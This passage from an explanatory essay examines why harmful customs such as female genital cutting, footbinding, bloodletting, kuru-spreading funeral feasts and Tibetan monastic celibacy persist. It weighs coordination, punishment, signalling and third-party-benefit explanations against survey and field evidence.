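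Information, by contrast, lowers the number of families needed to tip the village. If families learn about the later complications and come to put the cost at 6, the threshold rises to 80 percent and just over 20 percent of families are enough. But behaviour may not change until that many families act together, so Mackie advises reformers to measure progress by what people think rather than what they do.

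The Chinese reformers also helped families act together by forming associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons provided husbands for the daughters. In the cutting example, if 10 percent of families stopped but still met partners at random, each family that stopped would get a payoff of only 1, while families that kept cutting would get 5. If the 10 percent married their children to each other, each would get 10.

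A real association of that size would offer fewer suitable partners, so Mackie distinguishes the number of families that must join before members are better off than under the old custom from the number that must change before everyone else follows. Teaching people about the harm lowers both numbers, and each new member makes the association more attractive to join. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal had come up with the same kind of pledge without knowing about his article.

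In the game, any mixture of families that cut and families that don't is unstable. Efferson and colleagues found the same in a version where families could choose whether to insist on a matching partner and could form separate marriage pools. If the game is right, nearly all families in a community should cut or nearly none should, and communities ranked by cutting rate should show a gap between the low rates and the high ones. Efferson and colleagues looked for both patterns in 45 Sudanese communities and found neither.

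The predictions are less sharp if families differ in their reasons. Imagine a village where 60 percent of families cut because they think their religion requires it, 20 percent would never cut, and the remaining 20 percent care only about marriage, with the payoffs in the table. If this last group cuts, the village is at 80 percent and cutting gives them a payoff of 4 instead of 2, so they continue. If they don't cut, the village is at 60 percent and not cutting gives them 4 instead of 2, so they don't start. The village can stay at either level, and neither is near 0 or 100 percent. A missing gap therefore counts against the idea that coordination keeps a whole village cutting or not cutting, but coordination could still matter to some families. Efferson and colleagues draw the same distinction.

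### Punishing people who stop

In the marriage game, a family that stops cutting loses by failing to find a match, even if nobody disapproves of it. Punishment, by contrast, requires someone to make an effort to hurt the rule-breaker, for example by damaging property, spreading gossip or refusing help.

Suppose a village of 20 households has a useless rule that each must burn grain worth 4 after the harvest. If one household refuses, each of the other 19 does damage worth 1 to its property and loses 0.2 in time and trouble doing so. A household that refuses alone therefore saves 4 but loses 19. As Smith points out, following a norm is in a person's own interest when others punish those who break it.

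It is less clear why the neighbours would punish anyone, since a household that burned its grain but left the punishing to others would save 0.2 each time. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this a second-order free-rider problem. People who obey the rule without enforcing it do slightly better than the enforcers and gradually replace them, until it is safe to break the rule.

Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that the problem disappears if people also punish those who fail to punish. In the example, a neighbour who stays at home now saves 0.2 and loses 18, because the 18 remaining enforcers punish that neighbour. Everyone therefore burns grain and enforces the rule, although the village would be richer without it. The reasoning holds whether or not the rule is useful, which is why the title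 includes "or anything else". Villagers could enforce a ban on washing or a duty to injure their children in the same way, as long as being punished was worse than complying.

Such a rule can be harder to escape than a marriage convention, even though it benefits nobody. Suppose that rebels neither burn grain nor punish anyone, and that each enforcer attacks each rebel once. If 13 of the 20 households rebel, each rebel loses 7 to the remaining enforcers. Each enforcer loses only 6.6, with 4 from burning grain and 2.6 from attacking rebels, so the rebels have reason to give in. With 14 rebels, each rebel loses 6 and each enforcer loses 6.8, so the rule collapses. Breaking the rule therefore takes 70 percent of the village.

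The solution requires someone to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end, which Henrich and Boyd (2001) find unsatisfactory. They add that it doesn't help much if punishers gain more than they lose, because punishing can then spread only to a modest share of people before others leave the work to them. Conformity might help, because when nearly everyone obeys, there is hardly anyone to punish, and a person gains almost nothing by refusing to do it. Even a weak tendency to copy the majority could outweigh that small advantage.

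*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) found that players in laboratory experiments punished each other to enforce rules that made their whole group poorer. It is less certain how often this happens elsewhere. *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) notes considerable disagreement about whether people outside Western societies and economic games will accept a loss to punish someone who hasn't harmed them. Punishers also have to find out who broke the rule. Bound feet are visible, but most people can't see whether a woman has undergone genital cutting, so a family that feared only its neighbours could lie about it.

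### Harm as proof of a hidden quality

Sometimes a practice is worth following because it is burdensome. A costly signal is an act that credibly shows a hidden quality because it brings a net benefit to people who have the quality and a net loss to people who lack it.

For example, the merchants in a small sect might lend each other money without contracts. Membership is worth 10 to anyone who gets in, including swindlers, so the merchants admit only people who complete a long fast. The burden of fasting is 6 for a sincere believer, because he finds some meaning in it, and 12 for a swindler. A believer therefore gains 4 by joining, while a swindler would lose 2 and stays away. If the fast were half as long, the burden would be 3 for a believer and 6 for a swindler. Swindlers would then gain 4 by joining, so completing the fast would no longer show that someone was sincere.

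A test that is easier for believers might keep swindlers out just as well. Perhaps believers have attended services for so many years that reciting the sect's prayers from memory would cost them only 1, while learning the prayers would cost a swindler 11. Believers would then gain 9 instead of 4. But the first applicant who offers to recite prayers instead of fasting incurs the cost of 1 and gets nothing in return, because the merchants trust only people who have fasted. The sect can keep requiring fasting indefinitely unless its members agree to change the test, so they now have a coordination problem as well.

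Believers might even be better off without a test. If half of all applicants were sincere and the merchants lent everyone half as much, membership would be worth 5 to each applicant, more than the 4 that believers gain by fasting. But once the fast exists, a believer who skips it looks like a swindler. Whether the fast harms the sect as a whole depends on how much money it saves the lenders.

Signals can also become more demanding over time. Barrett and Armstrong describe arms races in which people compete to show religious devotion or group loyalty in ways that are harder and harder to fake. If swindlers got used to hunger and could complete the fast at a cost of 9, the merchants would have to lengthen it, and the believers would suffer more.

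Under the signalling condition, a girl's pain during genital cutting can't show that she will be a faithful wife, because it hurts just as much if she won't be. Infibulation may instead reassure a husband because it physically obstructs sex. Footbinding works better as a signal of a family's wealth, since a poor family that needed its daughter to work in the fields lost more by crippling her. The economist Thorstein Veblen saw the custom as a display of wealth, but Mackie objects that this doesn't explain why nearly everyone in a place followed it, including families who opposed it. When every family binds its daughters' feet, bound feet no longer show which families are rich, though smaller feet still might.

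### Practices that pay someone else

A practice can also last because it benefits people other than those it harms. *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint* (André, Baumard and Boyer, 2023) argues that researchers have focused too much on the people who adopt ideas and too little on those who produce them. Stories, rituals and remedies take effort to produce, so their producers presumably get something in return.

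Their audience may benefit too. A parent who sings a baby to sleep helps the baby, and rules for sharing a fishery can help everyone who fishes there. But André and colleagues also describe "selfish" production, in which the producer gains at the audience's expense. Their clearest example is a cult leader who takes money, labour and sex from followers. They also mention the diviners and shamans found in many small societies, who can gain status and goods from rituals that may do little for their clients.

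People's readiness to trust warnings makes this easier. For example, a diviner might sell a worthless amulet for 3 a year to a household that believes there is a 20 percent chance that, without it, a spirit will do damage worth 20. The household's expected loss without the amulet is 4, so buying it makes sense given that belief. With 50 such clients, the diviner earns 150 a year and can spend a good part of it on maintaining their fear. No client has nearly as much to gain from exposing the fraud.

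André and colleagues acknowledge that whether the clients lose must be decided case by case. A healer's useless medicine, for example, may make patients feel better through the placebo effect. They also suggest that rules restricting women might have some benefits for women as well as men, by making infidelity riskier, and note that some women support such rules. That support is weak evidence of a benefit, because in the marriage game a mother has good reason to insist on cutting even though she and her daughter would be better off if nobody did it.

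People with enough power can impose a practice without persuading anyone. In Mackie's account, rulers could force footbinding or infibulation on the women they controlled, whether or not the women believed in it. People without that power may also benefit from a practice. Mackie cites a study by the anthropologist Rose Oldfield Hayes, who found that infibulation in Sudan helped midwives keep their role and status. This doesn't show that midwives keep the practice going, since they may only be supplying what families ask for. One test would be to offer midwives other work that is as well paid and respected. If families then looked for someone else to do the cutting, the midwives' interests weren't what sustained the practice.

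### Telling the mechanisms apart

A practice can depend on different mechanisms at different times. In Mackie's account, footbinding began because it served powerful men, spread as families competed for rank, and lasted because families needed marriage partners. Knowing why a custom began may therefore be of little help in ending it. The table shows, for each mechanism, what researchers should see if it is now the main one sustaining a practice.

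| Mechanism | Who follows the practice | What happens to someone who stops alone | What should end the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Nearly everyone or nearly no one in each community, with a gap between the two kinds | They lose partners, even if nobody wants to punish them | Enough people switch together and know that the others have switched |
| Punishment | Nearly everyone where others can check, fewer where they can't | Neighbours punish them, and may punish anyone who refuses to join in | Enough people stop punishing, or rule-breakers can hide |
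| Costly signal | Mostly people with the quality, for whom it costs less | Others doubt that they have the quality | People accept a cheaper test that is still too expensive to fake |
| Gain to someone else | People whom the beneficiary can persuade or control | The beneficiary loses by it and tries to win them back or force them | The beneficiary loses power, or gains more from something else |

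## Case histories: kuru, bloodletting, footbinding and celibacy

Four much-discussed customs provide at least a partial test of the models of copying and incentives: bloodletting, footbinding, the funeral feasts that spread kuru, and the Tibetan practice of sending a son to a monastery.

### Kuru and the delay that hid its cause

When someone died among the South Fore of the Papua New Guinea highlands, the women of the family usually ate the body. *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2008) explains the beliefs behind this practice. The Fore believed that each person had five souls, which relatives had to send safely to the land of the dead. Worms would eat a buried body and maggots would eat one left on a platform, so they thought it better that people who loved the dead person eat it. Those who ate out of love and grief received blessings. One of the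 souls was dangerous while the body decayed, so women related by marriage kept it inside their wombs, where it couldn't hurt the family. Nothing could go to waste, so the women even crushed the bones and cooked them with wild grass.

By local accounts, kuru began around 1900 in Uwami, a village of the neighbouring Keiagana people. Someone there had probably developed Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a brain disease that arises by chance in one or two people per million each year. Its infectious agent is a prion, a misfolded protein. Some of the relatives who ate the body caught the disease, and when they died, others caught it by eating their bodies. Victims trembled, lost control of their movements and always died.

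Among the South Fore, women and small children ate most of the human flesh. Boys left their mothers' houses between the ages of six and ten, and men rarely ate any. The brain, which contained most of the infection, also went to women and children. Small children weren't supposed to eat it, because many people thought it would stunt their growth, but their mothers often gave in when they asked.

Kuru therefore killed mainly women, and the custom that spread it clearly damaged both survival and reproduction. The anthropologist Shirley Lindenbaum, who began working with the Fore in 1961, puts the deaths between 1957 and 1977 at about 2,500. In *Understanding kuru* (2008), she reports that in one sample of 125 men, 63 had no living wife and 10 had never married. Widowers dug gardens, cooked and raised children alone. Liberski, Gajos and colleagues (2019) report in *Kuru, the First Human Prion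 Disease* that the death rate approached 35 per 1,000 people in some villages. The South Fore had 1.67 males for every female, and the ratio later rose to two or even three.

The cause of the damage was much harder to see. People typically fell ill between 4 and 20 years after the feast that infected them, and some after more than 50. A woman who attended three feasts a year and fell ill 12 years after the fatal one would have come home healthy from 36 feasts in between. Nearly all the other women attended too, so she had hardly anyone to compare herself with. Copying healthy neighbours wouldn't have helped, because a neighbour could carry the infection for decades and look well.

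Trained investigators also struggled to find the cause. They arrived in 1957, and by 1961 most favoured a genetic explanation. Lindenbaum and Robert Glasse went to collect family trees that were meant to confirm it. They found that many victims weren't close blood relatives, and that old people could remember a time before kuru. They suggested that cannibalism spread the disease, but few people took much notice until 1966, when chimpanzees injected with victims' brain tissue developed a similar illness. The first two animals took about 20 months to show symptoms.

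Some of the Fore's neighbours worked out enough to protect themselves, so delay is not the whole explanation. In *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru*, Whitfield, Pako and colleagues (2017) combined interviews with 55 years of disease records and found that several groups to the north had decided that kuru was contagious and had stopped eating people who died of it.

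| Group | Who ate the brain and organs | What they did with kuru victims | Course of the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Fore | Women of all ages and small children | Went on eating them | Over 60% of all cases; last death in 2009 |
| Most of the North Fore | Women and children | Ate them at first, later stopped | No deaths after 1985 |
| Kanite, Kamano and other northern groups | Mostly older women | Ate them at first, soon stopped | Faded out |

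The South Fore knew about contagion and refused to eat people who had died of dysentery or leprosy. But the long delay between infection and illness obscured the cause of kuru, and they blamed it on sorcerers, who supposedly hid a scrap of the victim's hair, food or clothing in swampy ground. Sorcery could explain every death without casting suspicion on the funeral feasts. The belief also directed their efforts toward hunting for the sorcerer, consulting distant healers and, in 1962 and 1963, holding public meetings to denounce the killings.

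The neighbours' behaviour also helps to show that the practice was cultural. Some border villages of the Gimi, another neighbouring people, followed South Fore funeral customs and ate kuru victims. These villages had far more kuru deaths than the other Gimi, most of whom didn't eat victims. Whitfield and colleagues found that known genetic differences couldn't explain where the disease spread.

Kuru is weaker evidence that a deadly custom can last for many generations. The feasts began before the disease, about a decade earlier by Lindenbaum's original estimate and more by later evidence, and they may have done little harm until it arrived. They were deadly for about half a century before Australian officials and missionaries stopped them, although the South Fore secretly ate some of their dead until the mid-1950s. None of the more than 2,700 recorded victims was born after 1959. Without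 this intervention, the Fore might eventually have reached their neighbours' conclusion, or they might have kept looking for sorcerers.

### Bloodletting and the appeal of a bad idea

European healers practised bloodletting for over 2,000 years, even though patients could faint within minutes. In 1799, doctors drew about 3.75 litres of blood from George Washington in ten hours, and he died of the throat infection they were treating. It was hard to tell the harm of bleeding from the illness, and many practitioners considered fainting a good sign. When the French physician Pierre Louis showed in the 1830s that bleeding didn't cure pneumonia, some of his colleagues still trusted tradition and their own experience more than his figures.

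Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier argued in 2015 that the idea of bloodletting is attractive in itself, because if something bad inside the body is causing pain, it seems natural to let it out. This would be a content bias. The prestige of physicians also seems an obvious explanation, since Galen, the most influential doctor of the Roman Empire, had recommended bleeding and later generations deferred to him. The researchers tested their idea with a survey of other cultures, experiments and a simulation.

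The survey found therapeutic bloodletting in 60 cultures, on every inhabited continent. A standard sample of 60 societies, chosen so that few share a recent ancestor, included 15 that practiced it. Different cultures used it for different illnesses and had different theories about why it worked, so people probably invented it many times. The influence of Greek and Roman physicians can't explain its popularity among people who had never heard of them.

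In the experiments, Americans read short stories and retold them to the next person in a chain. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other treatments, and a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. When the healer in a story cut somewhere other than the painful spot, later tellers tended to move the cut to where it hurt. Healers around the world show a similar preference, at least sometimes drawing blood from the affected part in 11 of 14 cultures with good descriptions.

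This is good evidence that bloodletting can appear and spread without famous doctors, but much weaker evidence about why Europeans kept doing it for so long. People who remember a story about bleeding won't necessarily agree to be bled, and three-quarters of the sampled societies had no recorded bloodletting, so the appeal can't be irresistible. Europe is also the only continent where healers drew blood away from the painful part more often than at it. If intuition favours cutting where it hurts, European healers may have followed learned medical theories instead, and physicians' prestige would then have mattered. Hong (2023) points out in *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies* that the two explanations are compatible. Appeal helps to explain why people prefer some kinds of treatment, while prestige and conformity may keep a treatment going once people have it.

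A newer experiment, *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an appealing idea can survive when it lowers people's scores. The 480 participants fed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 units, yellow 6 and red 10, and the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. Half saw grey plants and half saw coloured ones, but the plants' colours did not affect the score. Each person had six tries and then wrote advice. People in the next generation saw the advice and final scores of three earlier players and picked one to learn from.

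Over four generations, scores in the grey version rose by about 17 points per generation, from about 660. In the coloured version they didn't clearly improve. Many people there matched nutrients to plants by colour and fed purple plants a mixture of red and blue, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. They chose the highest scorer as their model 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in the grey version, so they weren't ignoring success. But they tried fewer different solutions, which left fewer good ones for others to copy. The appealing idea of matching colours held back improvement, but it didn't take over completely. The most common matching solution made up only 16 percent of those passed on.

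Delay can protect a useless treatment too. Hong modelled patients who know of two treatments, try one, and switch to the other if they haven't recovered by the time their patience runs out. They credit their recovery to whichever treatment they took last. The next generation starts with the treatment that people credit. If a fraction *a* of patients recover in time on the better treatment and a fraction *b* on the worse one, the share who start with the better treatment settles at

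(1 − b)/(2 − a − b)

With invented values of 80 percent for *a* and 40 percent for *b*, the share of people who trust the better treatment is 75 percent, so a quarter go on trusting the worse one. If patients switch treatments sooner, and only 30 and 10 percent recover in time, the share drops to about 56 percent. Because of its reputation, people try the better treatment first, and then credit the second one when they finally get well. Hong saw something similar among the Nuosu of southwest China, where many praised a traditional healer and mentioned only when asked that they had been to the hospital first. Bloodletting benefits from this effect and also from slow recovery, which keeps a useless treatment on display for longer.

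### Footbinding as a route to marriage or a way to keep girls working

In Mackie's account, families bound their daughters' feet because other families wouldn't accept a bride with natural feet. A rival account holds that parents crippled their daughters partly to keep them at work spinning thread, which earned money. Young children don't like sitting still for hours, and bound feet made it hard for a girl to run off and play. On this view, the custom collapsed when factory cloth made the girls' work worthless.

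If footbinding destroyed a girl's ability to work, only something as important as marriage could make it worthwhile to her family. But the evidence on how badly it disabled women is mixed. *A Pilot Study on Gait Kinematics of Old Women with Bound Feet* describes walking and rising from a chair as difficult, and running or dancing as nearly impossible. *Functional Adaptation of the Calcaneus in Historical Foot Binding* cites survivors who could dance, ride a bicycle and bowl. Rich women had servants to help them, while women in the countryside had to adapt. The last survivors may also have been unusually fit, so neither description is necessarily typical.

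Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates developed the labour explanation by interviewing elderly village women about their feet and the work they had done as girls. They linked binding to handwork such as spinning and weaving. *Economic correlates of footbinding* also finds strong links between binding and economic conditions, and challenges the common view that footbinding shows culture overriding a family's economic interests. However, these links don't show whether the binding or the work came first. Families who had already bound a daughter's feet for marriage would naturally give her work she could do sitting down.

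Melissa Brown and colleagues tested the marriage explanation and found little sign that rural women with bound feet in the early twentieth century had married into richer families. This counts against the idea that ordinary families used binding to raise their status, but much less against Mackie's claim about why the custom lasted. On his account, binding a girl's feet where everyone else does so only keeps her from being left unmarried. To test that, researchers would need to check whether women with natural feet had trouble finding husbands when nearly everyone around them still practised binding.

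The economists Xinyu Fan and Lingwei Wu, who used historical county records, combined the two explanations. They argue that families competed for good husbands, and that the work a girl could do with bound feet determined how much they gave up to compete. This seems more plausible than a single cause for a custom that lasted so long and spread so widely, since a family could want its daughter both to marry well and to spin.

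The dispute matters outside China because campaigners against genital cutting have used the Chinese reformers' public pledges as a model. If factories had already removed the reason for binding, the practice may have been easier to end than it appears. The best evidence would come from neighbouring districts where the pledges and the factory cloth arrived at different times. If binding collapsed when the pledges arrived, while hand spinning was still profitable, Mackie would be right about how it ended.

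### Celibate sons and their parents' grandchildren

A monk who keeps his vows has no children, so his celibacy is maladaptive when measured by his reproductive success. But until recently, Tibetan parents in parts of western China often made this choice for a son, sending him to a monastery when he was between seven and ten. The parents might gain if his brothers then had more children than they would have otherwise.

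Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, tested this with a 2017 survey of 530 households in 21 villages in Gansu. "Inclusive fitness" counts an act's effect on relatives' reproduction as well as one's own. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers weren't monks, and about as many as only sons. The wives of men with a monk brother also had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one. A monk gives up his share of the family's herds, and his brothers don't have to compete with him for a wife.

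Micheletti and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which selection favoured making a minority of sons celibate, but only when the parents decided. The son's interests differ from his parents' because he shares half his genes with his own child but only a quarter with his brother's child. He therefore needs two extra nephews or nieces to make up for each child he gives up. His parents share a quarter of their genes with every grandchild, whichever son is the father, so they need only one extra grandchild to make up for each one lost.

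In *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) objected that when parents have two sons, one son having 1.75 times as many children doesn't make up for the other's celibacy. If a man usually has two children, two lay brothers have four between them, while a monk's only brother has 3.5. Parents with three sons would have seven grandchildren instead of six if one son became a monk, but the government limited families to three children, so most didn't have three sons. Von Pein and her colleagues also objected that the comparison of fathers included men with one son or none, who were very unlikely to have a monk in the family.

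In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (2023), Micheletti, Ge and colleagues noted that monks are usually younger sons, and younger sons have fewer children anyway. Among men who had a brother and weren't monks, firstborns had 1.08 children on average and younger brothers had 0.45. When the researchers compared only firstborn men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was not.

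By that figure, the parents gain if the younger son would otherwise have had fewer than 59 percent as many children as his elder brother. The averages imply 42 percent, which supports the reply. But the sample included men born as late as 2000, and younger brothers have had less time to have children. By the end of their lives, the gap between brothers could be much smaller, and the parents' gain might disappear.

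The new comparison of fathers was less favourable to the original claim. Among 236 men with at least two sons, those with a monk son had about 14 percent more grandchildren, but the uncertainty ranged from 14 percent fewer to 51 percent more. Micheletti and colleagues attribute this result to the small sample, and add that if families already send the best number of sons to monasteries, fathers of monks should have no advantage. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since an advantage and no difference would both fit it. If giving up a son brought no benefit, one would expect a very large loss to the parents, and the data do weigh against that.

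Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) compared 352 societies in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* and found some support for the idea. If celibacy eases competition between siblings, it should be more common where families have land to divide. The researchers found an 89 percent probability that inherited land goes with more celibacy, and stronger evidence that celibacy is rarer where men have several wives. However, Buddhist and Christian societies accounted for much of the overall pattern. Celibacy may have served landowning families in both, or two religions that happened to value celibacy may have spread among such families.

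Nobody in this dispute measured what the monks themselves thought of their lives. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* found lower death rates among older people with a monk in the household, but that is again a benefit to the relatives. Some monks may have been happier in the monastery than on a poor farm, and others may have badly wanted families, but counting grandchildren can't show which monks felt which way.

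### Striking customs and unmeasured costs

Scholars write about these customs because they are striking. A practice that kills a tenth of a village attracts doctors and anthropologists, while one that leaves people slightly hungrier may go unrecorded. Customs so damaging that people quickly dropped them are also less likely to leave records. Like Edgerton's examples, these cases therefore can't show how common harmful customs are or which mechanism usually sustains them.

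The amount of harm is often uncertain as well. Researchers tracked deaths from kuru for over half a century, but few other customs have a comparable record. The anthropologist Robert Aunger tried to estimate the harm done by food taboos in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. How much a taboo on eating a certain antelope harms a hungry woman depends on how often anyone catches one, whether she eats something else instead, and whether her relatives eat her share or save it for her children.

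Even a careful study could miss a small harm. Suppose women who follow a taboo have 2 percent fewer surviving children than women who don't, or 5.88 instead of 6 on average. If family sizes typically differ from the average by 2.5 children, researchers would need about 7,000 women in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No village is that large, and few anthropologists have interviewed that many people.

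## Surveys of female genital cutting

Researchers have probably tested rival explanations of female genital cutting more directly than those of any other harmful custom. Footbinding ended before anyone could survey it on a large scale, and the Fore had given up their funeral feasts before outsiders knew what caused kuru. Cutting continues, and since 1990 interviewers in many African countries have asked women whether they and their daughters have been cut. Their answers help show whether cutting leaves women with fewer children, whether families cut because other families do, and what might persuade them to stop.

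### The harm and its extent

The World Health Organization divides female genital cutting into four types. In the first, a cutter removes part or all of the clitoris, and in the second, the clitoris and part or all of the labia. The third and most severe type is infibulation, and the fourth covers everything else, such as pricking, scraping or burning the genitals. *Harmful Norms* (Congdon Fors, Isaksson and Lindskog, 2021) lists long-term effects including chronic pain, scar tissue, menstrual problems, painful sex, dangerous births, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Efferson and colleagues cite an estimate that, in six African countries, the girls who turn 15 in a single year will together lose nearly 130,000 years of life because cutting makes pregnancy and childbirth more dangerous.

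UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone cutting. The rate is between 87 and 98 percent in Somalia, Egypt and Sudan, and about 15 percent in Tanzania.

Most of these figures depend on what women tell interviewers. In two provinces of Burkina Faso in 1998, 89 percent of women said they had been cut, while gynaecologists found cutting in 93 percent of the women they examined. But answers can become unreliable when a government starts to enforce a ban. *Abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting (FGMC) is an emerging but costly parental investment* (Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues, 2023) describes repeated surveys of the Arsi Oromo, a farming and herding people in Ethiopia. In 2010, 90 percent of married women said they had been cut. In 2015 only about a fifth did, and some of the women who denied it had reported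 it five years earlier.

People hide their opinions too. Researchers can get around this by giving one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a statement in favour of cutting. People say only how many statements they agree with, so they don't reveal their view of any particular one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who support cutting. In an Ethiopian study, this method put support about 10 percentage points higher than direct questions did.

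### Surviving children in West Africa

Howard and Gibson's evidence that cutting might not lower fitness came from surveys in Burkina Faso, Ivory Coast, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal. The data covered more than 61,000 girls and women, according to the Philippine Inquirer's *Female genital cutting has 'evolutionary' drive*. Howard and Gibson measured fitness by the number of living children a woman had at 40. Women tended to have more living children at that age if they were cut in ethnic groups where most women were cut, or uncut in groups where most were not.

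According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), Howard's explanation is that fitting in brings a woman status, help from other women and a better choice of husbands. Gibson and colleagues found some independent evidence about marriage. Among 358 Arsi Oromo women in their first marriages, those who were cut had married earlier, and their parents had spent less on dowry. But the groom's family paid no more for a cut bride, so parents weren't cutting their daughters to get a higher bride price.

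The critics' main objection is that Howard and Gibson found only a correlation, and an uncut woman in a group where nearly everyone else is cut may differ from her neighbours in other ways. Macfarlane, writing in The Conversation, mentions access to maternity care and levels of disease. She also points out that the surveys couldn't include women who had died in childbirth. In Mali in 1990, about 1,100 women died for every 100,000 live births. At that rate, a woman who gave birth six times had a 6 percent chance of dying in one of the births. If cutting raised this to 9 percent, a survey of women who had reached 40 would miss the extra deaths and so underestimate the damage to fitness.

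Macfarlane adds that the analysis used a single survey from each of only five countries, although statisticians recommend at least 15 countries for this kind of model. The countries were also changing at different speeds. In Mali, almost as many daughters as mothers had undergone cutting, while in Burkina Faso far fewer daughters than mothers had.

Another objection, from Orchid Project, a charity that works to end cutting, is that the people whose opinion matters to a family are not the same as its ethnic group. Howard and Gibson had to use ethnicity because the surveys recorded it. The difference matters most for their advice to campaigners. Nature Middle East (2017) reported their prediction that cutting would slowly disappear from any society once prevalence fell below 50 percent. But a rate of 50 percent in an ethnic group could mean that half the families in every village cut, or that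 half the villages cut every girl and the others cut none. A campaign that worked in one case might well fail in the other.

Macfarlane seems right that the benefit is unproven. It is equally unproven that cut women have fewer surviving children, at least where most women are cut. Proving either claim wouldn't change the case against cutting, since a woman with constant pain and six living children has higher measured fitness than a healthy woman with five. Howard and Gibson stress in *Fitness consequences of a socially learned behaviour* that they aren't claiming any health benefit, and they hope that campaigns to end cutting can use their findings.

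### Sudanese villages with no clear norm

If families cut their daughters to make them marriageable, the marriage game predicts that nearly every family in a village will cut or nearly none will. Efferson and colleagues tested this prediction in the Sudanese state of Gezira and found a way to count cut girls without asking their parents.

Families there typically cut a girl by the summer before she starts school at six, and almost always put henna on her feet when they do. Young girls don't wear henna at any other time, and traces stay on their toenails for several weeks. In the summer of 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls, nearly all of those starting school in 45 communities. During routine examinations, doctors also asked the girls whether and when they had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

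In one of the 45 communities, every girl had undergone cutting. The other 44 had both cut and uncut girls, and no gap in the rates separated the communities into a low group and a high group. A statistical model that let every community differ fitted the data far better than one that divided them into two types.

One objection is that people may not marry within their village. Villages that intermarry should still all end up with the same custom. But a village could look mixed because it contains two sets of families that don't marry each other, one that cuts and one that doesn't. Efferson and colleagues asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage within the community because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and others said no. Even the version of the marriage game that allows for such families and for separate marriage pools has no stable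 mixture.

They also tested attitudes, which didn't require knowing who marries whom. In an implicit association test, 2,260 adults sorted drawings of cut and uncut girls together with recordings of good and bad words. Each person's score measured how much more readily they linked one kind of girl than the other with the good words. The scores formed a single hump close to zero, rather than the two humps expected if two opposing norms existed side by side. Communities with more cutting had more favourable average scores for cut girls, so the test measured something real. But individual scores are noisy, and enough noise can merge two humps into one, so the cutting rates are the stronger evidence.

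The rates could also be misleading. If some families wait to cut a girl until after she has started school, the researchers would have counted her as uncut, and a village where everyone eventually cuts would look mixed. A village in the middle of abandoning the custom would also look mixed. But if every village belonged to one of two types, either problem would be unlikely to produce such a smooth range of rates. Efferson and colleagues conclude that families who cut often live next door to families who don't.

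The pattern is different in other places. *Political Efforts to Eliminate Female Genital Cutting* (Kudo, 2019) compared Burkina Faso with its neighbours and found a fairly sharp gap in cutting rates between communities, much as the marriage game predicts.

### Thresholds that differ between families

Both patterns can arise if families respond to each other but need different amounts of company before they stop. Congdon Fors and colleagues describe a model of this, based partly on the work of the economist Lindsey Novak. Each mother weighs her own opinion of cutting against social pressure. In a simple version, she cuts her daughter if

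g + a(2r − 1) > 0

Here r is the share of families that cut, and a is how much she minds being different. The value she herself places on cutting is g, which is negative if she sees only the injury and positive if, for example, she thinks her religion requires it. She therefore cuts when r is above her personal threshold:

r = 1/2 − g/(2a)

Suppose a is 10. A mother for whom g is −4 has a threshold of 70 percent, the same as the families in the marriage game. If g is 6, the threshold is 20 percent, so she continues until 80 percent of families have stopped. If g is 12, the threshold is below zero, and she continues regardless of what other families do.

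The table shows three invented villages of 100 families each. All the families cut at first, and then a campaign persuades six in each village to stop. In the second and third villages, these six families have a threshold of 95 percent.

| Village | Families' thresholds | Cutting rate after everyone has adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 at 70% | 100%, because the six have reason to start again |
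| B | 50 always cut; ten each at 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% | 90% |
| C | 50 always cut; ten each at 95%, 91%, 81%, 71% and 61% | 50% |

In village B, the rate falls to 94 percent, so the other four families with a threshold of 95 percent also stop. The rate then stays at 90 percent because the next ten families will stop only if it falls below 85. In village C, the next ten families stop as soon as the rate falls below 91 percent, which leads the ten after them to stop, and so on until only the families that always cut are left. An outsider could hardly tell the two villages apart before the campaign.

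Village B could also have settled at 80, 70, 60 or 50 percent, even though half of its families pay close attention to their neighbours. Such villages, with different histories and numbers of firm believers, could together produce a smooth range of rates like the one in Sudan.

Novak studied communities in Burkina Faso in *Persistent Norms and Tipping Points* (2016). According to Congdon Fors and colleagues, her later published results showed that some communities seemed to have a tipping point after which cutting fell to zero, while in other communities only some families stopped.

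Cutting rates alone can't show whether families respond to each other, so Congdon Fors and colleagues looked for mothers who acted against their own opinions. Using surveys of 52,750 mothers and their eldest daughters in 11 African countries, they compared each daughter with slightly older girls from the same region and ethnic group. Among mothers with the same opinion, a daughter was 73 percentage points more likely to have undergone cutting if all the older girls had than if none had. The mother's support for cutting made a difference of 28 points.

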